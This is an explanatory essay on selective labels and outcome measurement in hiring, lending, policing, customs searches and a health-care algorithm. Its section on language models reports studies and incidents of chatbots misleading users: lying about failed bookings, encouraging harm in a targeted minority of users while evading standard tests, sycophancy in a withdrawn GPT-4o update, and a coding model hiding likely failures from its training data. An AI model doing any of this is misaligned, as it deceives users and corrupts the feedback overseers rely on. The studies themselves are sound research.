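First, they looked only at people who had been interviewed. Those with high scores from either model were much more likely to be hired than those with low scores. A separate model, trained to imitate the recruiters' choices, did not predict who would be hired. This comparison could be unfair to recruiters, though, because their most useful work may be rejecting weak applicants before the interview.

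The second method, inverse-probability weighting, produced the hiring yields in the table. If a model chose 200 applicants with similar records and recruiters had interviewed 10 of them, each of those 10 results would count 20 times.

This works only if recruiters did not use relevant information that is missing from the data. Li and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same standardised facts. However, recruiters could see which university someone had attended, while the data recorded only broader facts such as its rank. The estimate for the exploring model may also be less reliable than the estimate for the other model, because the exploring model is designed to choose people who resemble few past interviewees.

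The third method used the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters were good at spotting hidden talent, the applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

Li and colleagues then examined applicants who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Among these borderline applicants, those whom the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This supports using the model for close decisions, but it is weaker evidence about applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

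The company did not use either model. This limited how much the models could learn, because Li and colleagues could add a result only when a model and a recruiter had chosen the same person. For example, if the exploring model picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, the model learned only from those five.

The target also stayed the same. Exploration can show that the company would hire people it now overlooks, but it can't show whether managers are right about whom to hire. If interviewers undervalue some groups, both models will learn to do the same. Li and colleagues also had performance ratings and promotion records for a small number of employees. The models' scores matched these later outcomes better than the recruiters' choices did, though managers' opinions may have influenced the ratings and promotions too.

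### Loan examiners and long-run profit

*Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) shows how measuring a different outcome can reveal a bias that the usual measure hides. The paper studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less by chance. As in the earlier example of strict and lenient judges, the extra loans made by lenient examiners showed how loans to applicants near the approval threshold turned out.

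The lender wanted long-run profit but judged its examiners by a short-run measure. Dobbie and colleagues found no evidence of bias when they used the short-run measure, but when they used long-run profit, they found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants, who were more profitable than others at the approval threshold.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose borrowers near the threshold bring in an average of £10 on their first loan, whether or not they are immigrants. On later loans, immigrants bring in another £90 and other borrowers another £20. An examiner rewarded only for first loans has no reason to treat the two groups differently. But the lender is turning away immigrants who would have brought in almost £100 while accepting other borrowers who bring in £30.

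Dobbie and colleagues attribute the bias to this mismatch between the examiners' rewards and the lender's goal. If so, training examiners to be less prejudiced might achieve little, and a model trained on the short-run measure could have the same bias. Using data from past loans, the researchers also calculated that a decision rule based on predicted long-run profit could remove the bias and increase profit, but they did not trial the rule.

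The comparison assumes that lenient examiners differ from strict ones mainly in how readily they lend, not in how well they judge applicants. It also measures outcomes only for the lender. Someone who keeps borrowing at a high interest rate may be very profitable for the lender and still be worse off, so a model with this target could be fair to both groups by the lender's standard but harm borrowers in each.

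### When police stops fell in 2020

Natural experiments can also change how many decisions people make. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke, 2023) studied the sudden falls in police stops in Chicago and Philadelphia at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and during the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd. Around the time of the protests, pedestrian stops fell by 44% in Chicago and 74% in Philadelphia.

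When officers frisk fewer people, the hit rate should rise if they frisk the most suspicious people first and stay the same if they choose people at random. Suppose officers make 50 frisks on strong suspicion, of which 10% find a gun, and 50 on weak suspicion, of which 2% do. Dropping the weak-suspicion frisks raises the hit rate from 6% to 10%, while the number of guns found falls only from six to five.

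Abrams and colleagues focused on the protests because the pandemic had also kept many people off the streets. The table compares the three weeks before stops fell with the six weeks after. The last column is the number of frisks or searches multiplied by the hit rate.

| | Frisks or searches per day | Share that found a gun | Guns found per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, pedestrians | 42 → 26 | 5.8% → 9.1% | 2.4 → 2.4 |
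| Philadelphia, pedestrians | 25 → 7 | 2.8% → 4.4% | 0.7 → 0.3 |
| Chicago, vehicles | 84 → 44 | 2.5% → 3.0% | 2.1 → 1.3 |
| Philadelphia, vehicles | 105 → 19 | 3.7% → 5.6% | 3.9 → 1.1 |

Hit rates for guns rose in all four cases. In Chicago, police frisked far fewer pedestrians but still found about as many guns. In Philadelphia, the number of guns found fell almost as steeply as the number of searches, and Abrams and colleagues tentatively describe policing there as close to random.

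These raw figures could reflect the time of year, so Abrams and colleagues also compared the changes with those in the same weeks of earlier years. After this adjustment, the gun hit rate for pedestrian frisks was up by 2.6 percentage points in Chicago and 1.3 in Philadelphia. Seven of eight estimates for guns and all contraband were positive, but only three were statistically significant. The one that was not positive was for contraband found on pedestrians in Philadelphia, possibly because police there made fewer illegal frisks in search of drugs.

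### What else changed that summer

The fall in stops was not randomized, so Abrams and colleagues had to assume that its timing was unrelated to other changes that would affect hit rates, such as more people carrying guns. This assumption is plausible in Philadelphia, where violent crime did not change significantly. It is harder to accept in Chicago, where violent crime rose by 20% and shootings by over 45%. In eight Chicago police districts where shootings had risen much less, the gun hit rate for pedestrians still went up by 4 points, but with so few frisks the increase was not statistically significant.

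Stops in Philadelphia also fell for two reasons. The number of pairs of officers making stops dropped by about 75%, and the remaining pairs made about 35% fewer stops each. If the officers who no longer made stops had been the least skilled, the hit rate could have risen without anyone becoming more selective. Abrams and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only officers who were still making stops after the protests began, and got similar results. Following the same officers over time gives better evidence about individual judgment than comparing different officers, as in the analysis that found no link between Texas troopers' search rates and hit rates.

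Crime in Philadelphia fell after the drop in stops, and Abrams and colleagues found no evidence that stops deter crime in the short run. The study covers too short a period to rule out a slower effect.

The police did not adopt a new model or target, so the study shows only what happened when officers made fewer stops. A department could temporarily reduce stops to help test whether its officers can tell strong suspicion from weak. Unlike exploration, this doesn't require extra stops, but it provides no information about people the police would never have stopped.

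### Mixed results by race

Fewer stops did not reliably reduce racial disparities. After the protests, the share of stopped pedestrians who were Black fell from 76% to 71% in Philadelphia but barely changed in Chicago. Among people in stopped vehicles, the Black share fell from 79% to 75% in Philadelphia and rose from 63% to 70% in Chicago.

If Philadelphia officers had begun to require stronger evidence before stopping Black people, hit rates for Black people should have risen relative to those for others. In pedestrian stops, this happened for contraband as a whole, but relative hit rates for guns changed little. In vehicle stops, hit rates for Black people fell relative to those for others. The share of vehicle searches that found a gun rose from 3.9% to 5.3% for Black people and from 3.1% to 6.4% for everyone else.

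Abrams and colleagues suggest two explanations for the vehicle results. Black drivers and passengers may have become less likely to carry contraband during the protests. Or officers who feared accusations of racism may have let some Black people go with a warning without recording what they found, which would make the recorded hit rate too low. Neither explanation accounts for the different pattern among pedestrians.

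## Experiments with language models trained on later outcomes

The British lender judged its examiners by short-run results and missed what borrowers were worth to it later. Chatbot developers can make a similar mistake if they train on ratings that people give before acting on the chatbot's advice.

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. Developers often improve it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The rating is a proxy for how much an answer helps the user. Someone who asks which laptop to buy wants one that suits them, but at the end of the conversation they can judge only how good the advice sounds.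 *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that this stage of training often makes models more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

A chatbot can influence its rating because it talks to the person who rates it, whereas a model that selects tax returns can't talk to the auditor who checks them.

### Shoppers who learn what they bought

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether ratings improve if raters first learn how the advice turned out. In their main experiment, a customer at an online shop needs a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution, and can choose from three products. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The customer's "true utility" is:

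- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product without the feature
- for any other purchase, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the suitable TVs cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

During training, another language model played the customer. It consulted chatbots at two shops, decided what to buy and chose the shop with the better service. With immediate feedback, it made this choice without knowing whether its purchases were suitable. With hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated outcome that revealed whether each purchase had the feature. These were the results for one small chatbot:

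| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose and true utility fell. In one conversation, the customer bought a $1,010 TV after the chatbot claimed it had 8K resolution, although the list did not give its resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 TV, which did have 8K resolution.

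Liang and colleagues then had 200 people test two finished chatbots. Each person played a shopper, rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
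| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared the chatbots by their first ratings would have seen almost no difference. The participants weren't spending their own money, and none of their ratings went into training. But in a separate check, the AI customer preferred the same shop as most human participants in all 10 shopping scenarios, so it was a reasonable substitute for people in this simple task.

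### What a simulated outcome can replace

Suppose a TV is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that it does. A well-informed customer would value it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. If the chatbot persuades the customer that the chance is 95%, the customer's estimate rises to 0.9. A simulator that doesn't use the chatbot's claims will still give the TV 8K resolution only 10% of the time, so the TV's average value in hindsight stays at −0.8.

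Liang and colleagues therefore argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead, and the results with the small simulator support this. But a chatbot with no incentive to mislead can still learn the wrong target. If the simulator wrongly predicts that cheap TVs soon break, the chatbot will learn to recommend expensive ones. Simulation works well for facts already recorded, such as a TV's resolution, but finding out whether an untested treatment will help a patient requires real outcomes.

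The simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that feedback approaches an ideal judgment as raters see further ahead, if their choices reflect what they have seen, apart from random error. For example, if each month matters 90% as much as the month before, a rater who sees 12 months misses 28% of the total weight, compared with 2% for a rater who sees 36 months.

Hindsight about one choice can also miss better alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got the racks, but had no way of knowing that a cheaper dishwasher would have met the same need. This is a form of the selective labels problem, since the customer saw the outcome only for the chosen product.

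### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot had already been through safety training and rarely behaved badly at first, but it began to behave harmfully within a few rounds.

In one task, the chatbot tried to book travel for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. In another task, users described temptations such as drug use and gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them to give in, which it learned to do.

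Most real users would probably not reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second task with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from how they described themselves, and encouraged harmful behaviour only in their conversations. Among 1,000 users, encouraging only those 20 would win their approval without putting off the other 980.

Later experience did not always help. In a third task, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. These users knew how their first cigarette had turned out, but not how years of smoking would affect them.

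Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by adding standard safety examples to the training data, but this had little effect in the drug-use task, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtler ways of discouraging users from booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity detected no change in the chatbot that misled only 2% of users.

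These users were language models instructed to give flawed ratings. The experiments show what a chatbot can learn if such users exist, but not how common they are. Several other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

The two studies suggest that feedback improves a model if the person giving it knows the outcome and the model can't gain by influencing that person's judgment. The shopping experiment with hindsight largely met both conditions, because nothing the chatbot said could change a TV's resolution. But the travellers did not know that their bookings had failed, and the users tempted by drugs were judging the encouragement itself, which the chatbot could adjust to please them.

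### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

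The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

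Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both relied partly on users' immediate approval. OpenAI's release process also had no test for sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to add one and to block future releases over behaviour problems, even if user trials went well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

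### Training on hearts and thumbs-ups

An experiment at Meta isolated the effect of user approval more clearly. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted "Love" reactions, the heart symbols that users can attach to a message. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Han and colleagues then tested the versions on real users:

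| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason. Training the model to earn hearts made them a less reliable sign that a conversation had gone well.

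*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta report on chatbots that play characters, reached a similar conclusion. It found that a reward model trained on thumbs-ups favoured long answers over useful clarifying questions, and that thumbs-ups often followed flattery at the end of a conversation. The team decided not to train chatbots directly on predictions from such models and used the predictions only to help choose training examples.

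Predictions based on trained raters' preferences could also mislead. A reward model scored one new version of the chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on user conversations. But in a seven-day trial with real users, a measure of how deeply people engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The trial revealed an error that did not show up in the predicted ratings, though engagement may itself be the wrong goal.

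### Ratings after users have acted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for ones that could lead users to adopt false beliefs, or to make judgments or take actions that did not reflect their own values. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 conversations, depending on the subject. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects got a thumbs-up more often than average.

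The Decoder reports that approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's output in ways that did not reflect their values. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then said it did not sound like them and they regretted sending it. Shoppers' ratings similarly fell when they learned what they had bought.

But people who acted on false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, mostly kept believing them, even after losing money or damaging relationships. They did not see these consequences as evidence that the advice was bad. Delaying the rating may not help if the chatbot has also influenced how the person interprets what happened.

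This evidence is limited. Sharma and colleagues describe only about 50 cases of regretted messages and about 50 of actions based on false beliefs. They could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. People who choose to rate a chatbot also may not be typical users.

### Code that programmers keep

Programmers can often judge advice soon after receiving it by running the code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. In a trial with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1%.

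Composer also learned to exploit a gap in how Cursor recorded outcomes. Cursor originally discarded cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. This created selective labels by keeping its likely failures out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because Cursor did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

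Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in real use than in simulations, because users need working code. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But an edit with a hidden security flaw can stay in a program for years, and Cursor's measure would count it as a success. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer and clearer as the model takes on longer tasks, because programmers will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

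## Deployed systems that were corrected after outcomes were checked

An inspector who searches an airline passenger for drugs usually finds out within hours whether the suspicion was right. By the late 1990s, the US Customs Service had tens of thousands of these results a year, and they showed that its inspectors often searched the wrong people. After Customs changed its rules in 1999, searches fell steeply and a much larger share of them found something. This case involves human inspectors rather than a model, but few other institutions have checked the results of their decisions, changed how they make them, and published figures from before and after.

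### How inspectors chose passengers

The fullest account is *U.S. Customs Service* (2000), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. About 71.5 million passengers arrived on international flights in fiscal year 1998. Inspectors who suspected a passenger of hiding contraband could pat them down, then strip-search them or send them to a hospital for an X-ray. They made about 102,000 personal searches over fiscal years 1997 and 1998. Pat-downs found contraband 3% of the time, strip searches 23% and X-rays 31%.

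Customs inspectors worked from a handbook that listed 43 possible signs of smuggling. Customs had drawn up the list from officers' experience and past seizures, and had used it for over ten years. Relying on past seizures creates a selective labels problem, because a seizure can add evidence for a sign only if inspectors search people who show it. Smugglers who showed none of the signs would mostly have gone unsearched. In 1999, a Treasury review found that Customs did not routinely check whether its criteria were accurate or had become discriminatory. A Customs committee advised dropping the list because signs that once seemed suspicious might no longer mean anything.

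Passengers had complained well before these reviews. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anderson v. Cornejo*, one woman sued in October 1997 over a search at Chicago's O'Hare airport. By May 1998 the case had 18 named plaintiffs, all Black women, and another 38 filed a similar suit in 1999. Television reporters also investigated, including Renee Ferguson. The Ida B. Wells Society's *Strip-Searched at O'Hare* (1999) describes her work on O'Hare.

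At a hearing recorded in the House Ways and Means Committee's *U.S. Customs Service Passenger Inspection Operations* (2000), Representative John Lewis said that Customs inspectors in Atlanta had contacted him after a local station broadcast a report on searches there. They told him that Customs was systematically discriminating against some passengers. By then, Customs Commissioner Raymond Kelly had appointed an independent commission to review the searches.

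### What the search results showed

In its best-known finding, GAO estimated that among female US citizens whom inspectors had already chosen to search in fiscal 1998, Black women were nine times as likely as White women to be X-rayed. It also estimated that the Black women who were X-rayed were less than half as likely as the White women who were X-rayed to be carrying contraband.

The ninefold figure comes from a statistical model that assumed the racial gap was the same for men and women and in both years. A direct count for women in fiscal 1998 gives a ratio of about four, since inspectors sent 33 of 848 Black women and 15 of 1,467 White women for X-rays. These numbers are small, so it helps to add the two years together:

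| US citizens, fiscal 1997 and 1998 | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|
| Searched in any way | 1,746 | 2,946 |
| Sent for an X-ray | 87 (5.0%) | 27 (0.9%) |
| X-rays that found contraband | 22 (25%) | 14 (52%) |

Inspectors X-rayed Black women more often and had a lower hit rate when they did, so the benchmark test and the outcome test both suggest that inspectors acted on weaker evidence when X-raying them. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap in hit rates this large.

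Strip searches of men showed a different pattern. In fiscal 1998, inspectors strip-searched 7.4% of the White male citizens they searched and found contraband on 18% of those strip-searched. For Black male citizens, the figures were 6.5% and 34%. The lower rate of finds among White men suggests that inspectors strip-searched them on weaker evidence. Inspectors were misjudging who carried contraband, and their errors did not always disadvantage the same group.

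GAO did not conclude that inspectors had discriminated. The records did not include each flight's origin, which inspectors said they considered. If more Black women arrived from countries known as sources of drugs, that might explain some of the extra X-rays. But it would not easily explain why so many of those X-rays found nothing, unless a flight's origin was a poor guide to who was smuggling.

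Customs said it was pleased that GAO had found no pattern of discrimination. GAO replied that it had not assessed the causes of the pattern. Two years later, the Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG) still wrote that GAO had not found the selection of passengers to be unfair or discriminatory.

### Random checks of passengers who raised no suspicion

Search results alone can't show how many smugglers inspectors miss. Customs also had evidence from COMPEX (Compliance Examination), a program begun in 1995 that examined randomly chosen passengers whom inspectors had not picked out. According to GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), each large port examined about 12,000 people a year this way, or about 33 a day.

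Suppose a million passengers arrive at an airport in a year. Inspectors pick out 16,000 and find 500 violations, a hit rate of 3.1%. They also examine 12,000 of the others at random and find 24 violations, a rate of 0.2%. Targeted inspections are about 16 times as productive as random ones. But at a rate of 0.2%, the 984,000 passengers the inspectors did not pick out committed about 1,970 violations, so targeted inspections caught about 20% of the total. These invented figures are close to the averages that Customs reported for airports in fiscal 2000, when targeted inspections were 15.6 times as productive as random ones and caught 20.4% of serious violations.

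Customs called this ratio "targeting efficiency" and wanted it to reach 10 nationally by fiscal 2002. The results varied widely between the four airports that GAO visited:

| Airport | Goal for 1998 | Result in 1997 | Result in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 5 | 4.35 | 14.80 |
| New York (JFK) | 5 | 1.46 | 3.30 |
| Chicago (O'Hare) | 10 | 14.21 | 13.12 |
| Miami | 10 | 5.30 | 6.30 |

In 1997, inspectors at JFK were hardly better than chance at finding people breaking customs law. The hit rate for targeted searches could show this only when compared with the results of random checks.

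Some of the changes from year to year may be noise. In the example above, chance could easily have produced 15 or 33 random finds instead of 24, which would put the ratio between 11 and 25. The samples were also not truly random. An inspector GAO spoke to at Los Angeles monitored two lines of passengers but always selected from the same one. At a land crossing near San Diego, GAO saw inspectors look only briefly at a vehicle, apparently without questioning the occupants or checking their records, although both were mandatory.

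COMPEX covered every kind of violation, and its inspections consisted mainly of questioning people, checking records and looking through belongings. These inspections would probably have missed swallowed drugs, so the results were of little use for judging whether inspectors were X-raying the right people. The program also had little effect on decisions. Officials at all four airports told GAO that headquarters had taken no action on the results. Customs disputed a related criticism that it had given the ports no guidance, citing an August 1997 memorandum.

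### Fewer searches and more drugs

Customs made most of its changes in 1999. Inspectors now needed a supervisor's approval to pat someone down for contraband, and approval from the port director, the official in charge of the airport, to take anyone to a hospital. Six broad categories, such as nervous behaviour and inconsistent answers, replaced the 43 signs in the handbook. Inspectors received new training, and some airports offered a body scan as an alternative to a pat-down. From May 1999, a new team published weekly reports on search results by race and gender.

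Treasury OIG's *Trade and Passenger Processing* (2002) gives the results for air passengers:

| Fiscal year | Personal searches | Searches that found any violation | Drug seizures from searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 23,108 | 5.7% | 514 (2.2%) |
| 2000 | 9,013 | 14.0% | 645 (7.2%) |
| 2001 | 6,103 in eight months | 17.3% in six months | 736 (12.1%) in eight months |

The drug seizures include only cocaine, heroin and ecstasy. Treasury OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2002) gives an almost identical total of 9,012 searches for fiscal 2000, or about one for every 9,000 air passengers.

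According to *Report Says Customs Targeted Black Women for Drug Searches* (2000), Customs also more than halved its use of X-rays and other highly invasive searches in the first six months of fiscal 2000, compared with the same months a year earlier. Seizures from invasive searches rose by 18%.

### Did inspectors get better at choosing?

Dropping the least promising searches raises the hit rate but cannot increase the number of finds. The higher hit rate for violations in general may reflect only this. Treasury OIG states that Customs found more people breaking the law while searching fewer, but the published rates imply that successful searches fell from about 1,320 in fiscal 1999 to about 1,260 in fiscal 2000. There were more than 2,000 successful searches in fiscal 1998, when inspectors searched about 51,000 people.

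Drug seizures are better evidence of improvement because their number rose, and kept rising after searches had stopped falling. The 6,103 searches in the first eight months of fiscal 2001 equal about 9,150 a year, slightly more than in fiscal 2000, but the share that led to a drug seizure rose from 7.2% to 12.1%. Inspectors may have become better at spotting people with drugs, more passengers may have been carrying them, or inspectors may have received better intelligence about particular travellers. Customs had no comparison group, such as airports that kept the old rules for a year, so the figures can't separate these explanations.

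Customs introduced new approval rules, criteria, training and monitoring at nearly the same time, so the results can't show which reform mattered. The approval rules could have worked even if supervisors refused few requests, because inspectors who have to justify a search may not request one on weak grounds. In GAO's survey, inspectors reported that their superiors approved 93% of requests for strip searches and 75% of requests for X-rays.

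The trend had also started before all the reforms were in place. Customs told GAO that between fiscal 1998 and fiscal 1999 its hit rate rose from 3.5% to 5.7%, and searches fell by more than half. Lawsuits and news reports may already have made inspectors more cautious.

The national hit rate, the share of searches that find a violation, can rise even if no airport's rate does. In fiscal 2000, the hit rate was 52% in Miami and 51% in Atlanta, compared with 4% in Los Angeles and 3% in San Francisco. If one airport makes 500 searches with a 50% hit rate and another makes 9,500 with a 4% hit rate, the combined rate is 6.3%. If the second airport then cuts its searches to 2,500 and nothing else changes, the combined rate rises to 11.7%. Treasury OIG did not investigate why the airports differed or verify the data Customs supplied.

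The figures are strong evidence that Customs could search far fewer people without finding fewer drugs. There is weaker evidence that inspectors learned whom to search by checking outcomes.

### Black passengers after the reforms

Searches of Black passengers fell from 4,256 in fiscal 1999 to 2,441 in fiscal 2000, but searches of White passengers fell faster, from 7,244 to 2,835. Black passengers accounted for 27% of searches in fiscal 2000 and 32% in the first eight months of fiscal 2001. Their share in fiscal 1999 was lower than in 2001, but the exact figure is uncertain because inspectors did not record race in 2,666 searches. It was 18% if none of those passengers were Black and 30% if all of them were.

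A growing share does not necessarily mean inspectors were treating Black passengers worse. According to a news story reposted on Rave.ca, customs officials said that after the reforms, searches of Black, Hispanic and White travellers led to drug seizures at roughly similar rates. If so, the gap GAO found in X-ray results may have closed. But the officials were describing their own agency's record, and average hit rates can be equal across groups even if inspectors use a different threshold for searching each group.

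A benchmark test would compare each group's share of searches with its share of arriving passengers, but Customs did not know the passenger shares. Treasury OIG recommended that Customs work with the immigration service to collect the missing data from all arriving passengers. The two agencies were still working on this when Treasury OIG published *Protecting the Public* (2003), shortly before Customs moved to the Department of Homeland Security.

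Customs was already examining about 12,000 people at random at each large airport. If inspectors had chosen them properly and noted their race, a year's sample would have given each group's share of that airport's passengers to within about one percentage point, without Customs having to record the race of all 80 million air passengers a year.

In 2000, GAO had more directly recommended that Customs compare the characteristics of the people it searched with the results of the searches, and use the comparison to help decide whom to search. Customs agreed but chose to increase supervision instead, so GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO later also advised Customs to remind inspectors how to select random samples, and closed that recommendation as not implemented too.

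### A health-care score that mistook cost for need

The Customs reforms changed how inspectors looked for contraband, which had always been their target, whereas in the health-care case the target itself was the problem. US hospitals and insurers run programs that give extra attention to patients with complex needs, and many use software to find these patients. One widely used algorithm scored people by their predicted medical costs.

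*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for patients at a large teaching hospital with medical records of how ill they were. The algorithm predicted cost accurately for both Black and White patients. But at the score above which the hospital automatically considered patients for its program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

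The gap arose because the health system spent on average about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Suppose two patients each have four chronic conditions, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other costs $8,200 because she finds it harder to get to a doctor. A model trained on cost correctly predicts that she will cost less and ranks her lower, so she is less likely to get help that might have made up for the care she missed. According to Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), Black patients had to be much sicker than White patients before they received the extra care.

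Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that if the hospital chose patients at the same level of illness regardless of race, the share of Black patients among those it automatically considered would rise from 18% to 47%.

A count of chronic conditions can understate illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, because some of their conditions may be undiagnosed. This error would make Black patients look healthier than they are, so the true gap could be larger. The researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, and found that Black patients with the same score were sicker on these measures too.

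### Changing what the score predicts

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same data and training method but replaced the target with one that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

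In this result, "bias" means how much sicker Black patients were than White patients with the same score. Part of the improvement follows almost directly from the method, since a model that partly predicts illness will rank sick people higher. The useful finding was that the company could do this with data it already had, without a random audit or a different kind of model.

Adjusting the old predictions would not have had the same effect. Stanford HAI describes experiments by Stephen Pfohl, Nigam Shah and their colleagues, who trained models to predict outcomes such as death in hospital and readmission, then applied several standard methods for making predictions fairer. The methods reduced differences between groups but made the predictions less reliable. Equalising errors in predicting cost would also have corrected little in the cost algorithm, because its cost predictions were already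 unbiased.

The 84% figure comes from a test on stored records, so it does not measure how many hospitals began to use a new score or whether more Black patients received help as a result. At the time, Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the company, unpaid, to build the improvement into a later version. Patients would benefit from that version only if hospitals adopted it and had enough nurses and program places. This case therefore provides stronger evidence than the Customs case of what was wrong and how to fix it, but weaker evidence of what happened next.

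### Police stops in Oakland

Oakland's police department, whose drug records the PredPol simulations were based on, changed its practices under court pressure. The psychologist Jennifer Eberhardt began working on the case in 2014 as an expert for lawyers representing residents. In *After 23 Years of Oversight, Oakland's Police Reform Offers New Hope* (2026), she writes that stops of Black civilians fell by 43% after the department introduced new policies and training.

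In a 2020 TED talk, Eberhardt described one of the changes. The department added a question to the form that officers fill in for each stop, asking whether they had prior information tying the person to a specific crime. She said officers made about 32,000 stops in 2017 and 19,000 in 2018, and that crime continued to fall.

Like the approval rule at Customs, the question made officers think about their reasons before acting. But without hit rates from before and after the change, the fall in stops doesn't show that officers became better at choosing whom to stop. The numbers also imply that total stops fell by about 41%, so the share involving Black people would have changed very little. Crime can rise or fall for many reasons, so its continued decline is only weak evidence that the abandoned stops had been unnecessary. Eberhardt's account is an opinion piece by someone who took part in the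 reforms. It appeared in September 2026, when a federal judge was about to decide whether to end the court's oversight.

### Who found the fault and who could fix it

In all three cases, people outside the institution pressed for the change or found the evidence for it. Outside researchers did the same with the tax audits.

| | Who exposed the problem | Who could change the system | What changed |
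|---|---|---|---|
| Customs searches | Passengers, journalists, some inspectors and GAO | The Customs Commissioner | Approval rules, criteria, training and monitoring |
| Health-care score | Researchers with access to medical records | The algorithm's maker | The target, in a test on stored records |
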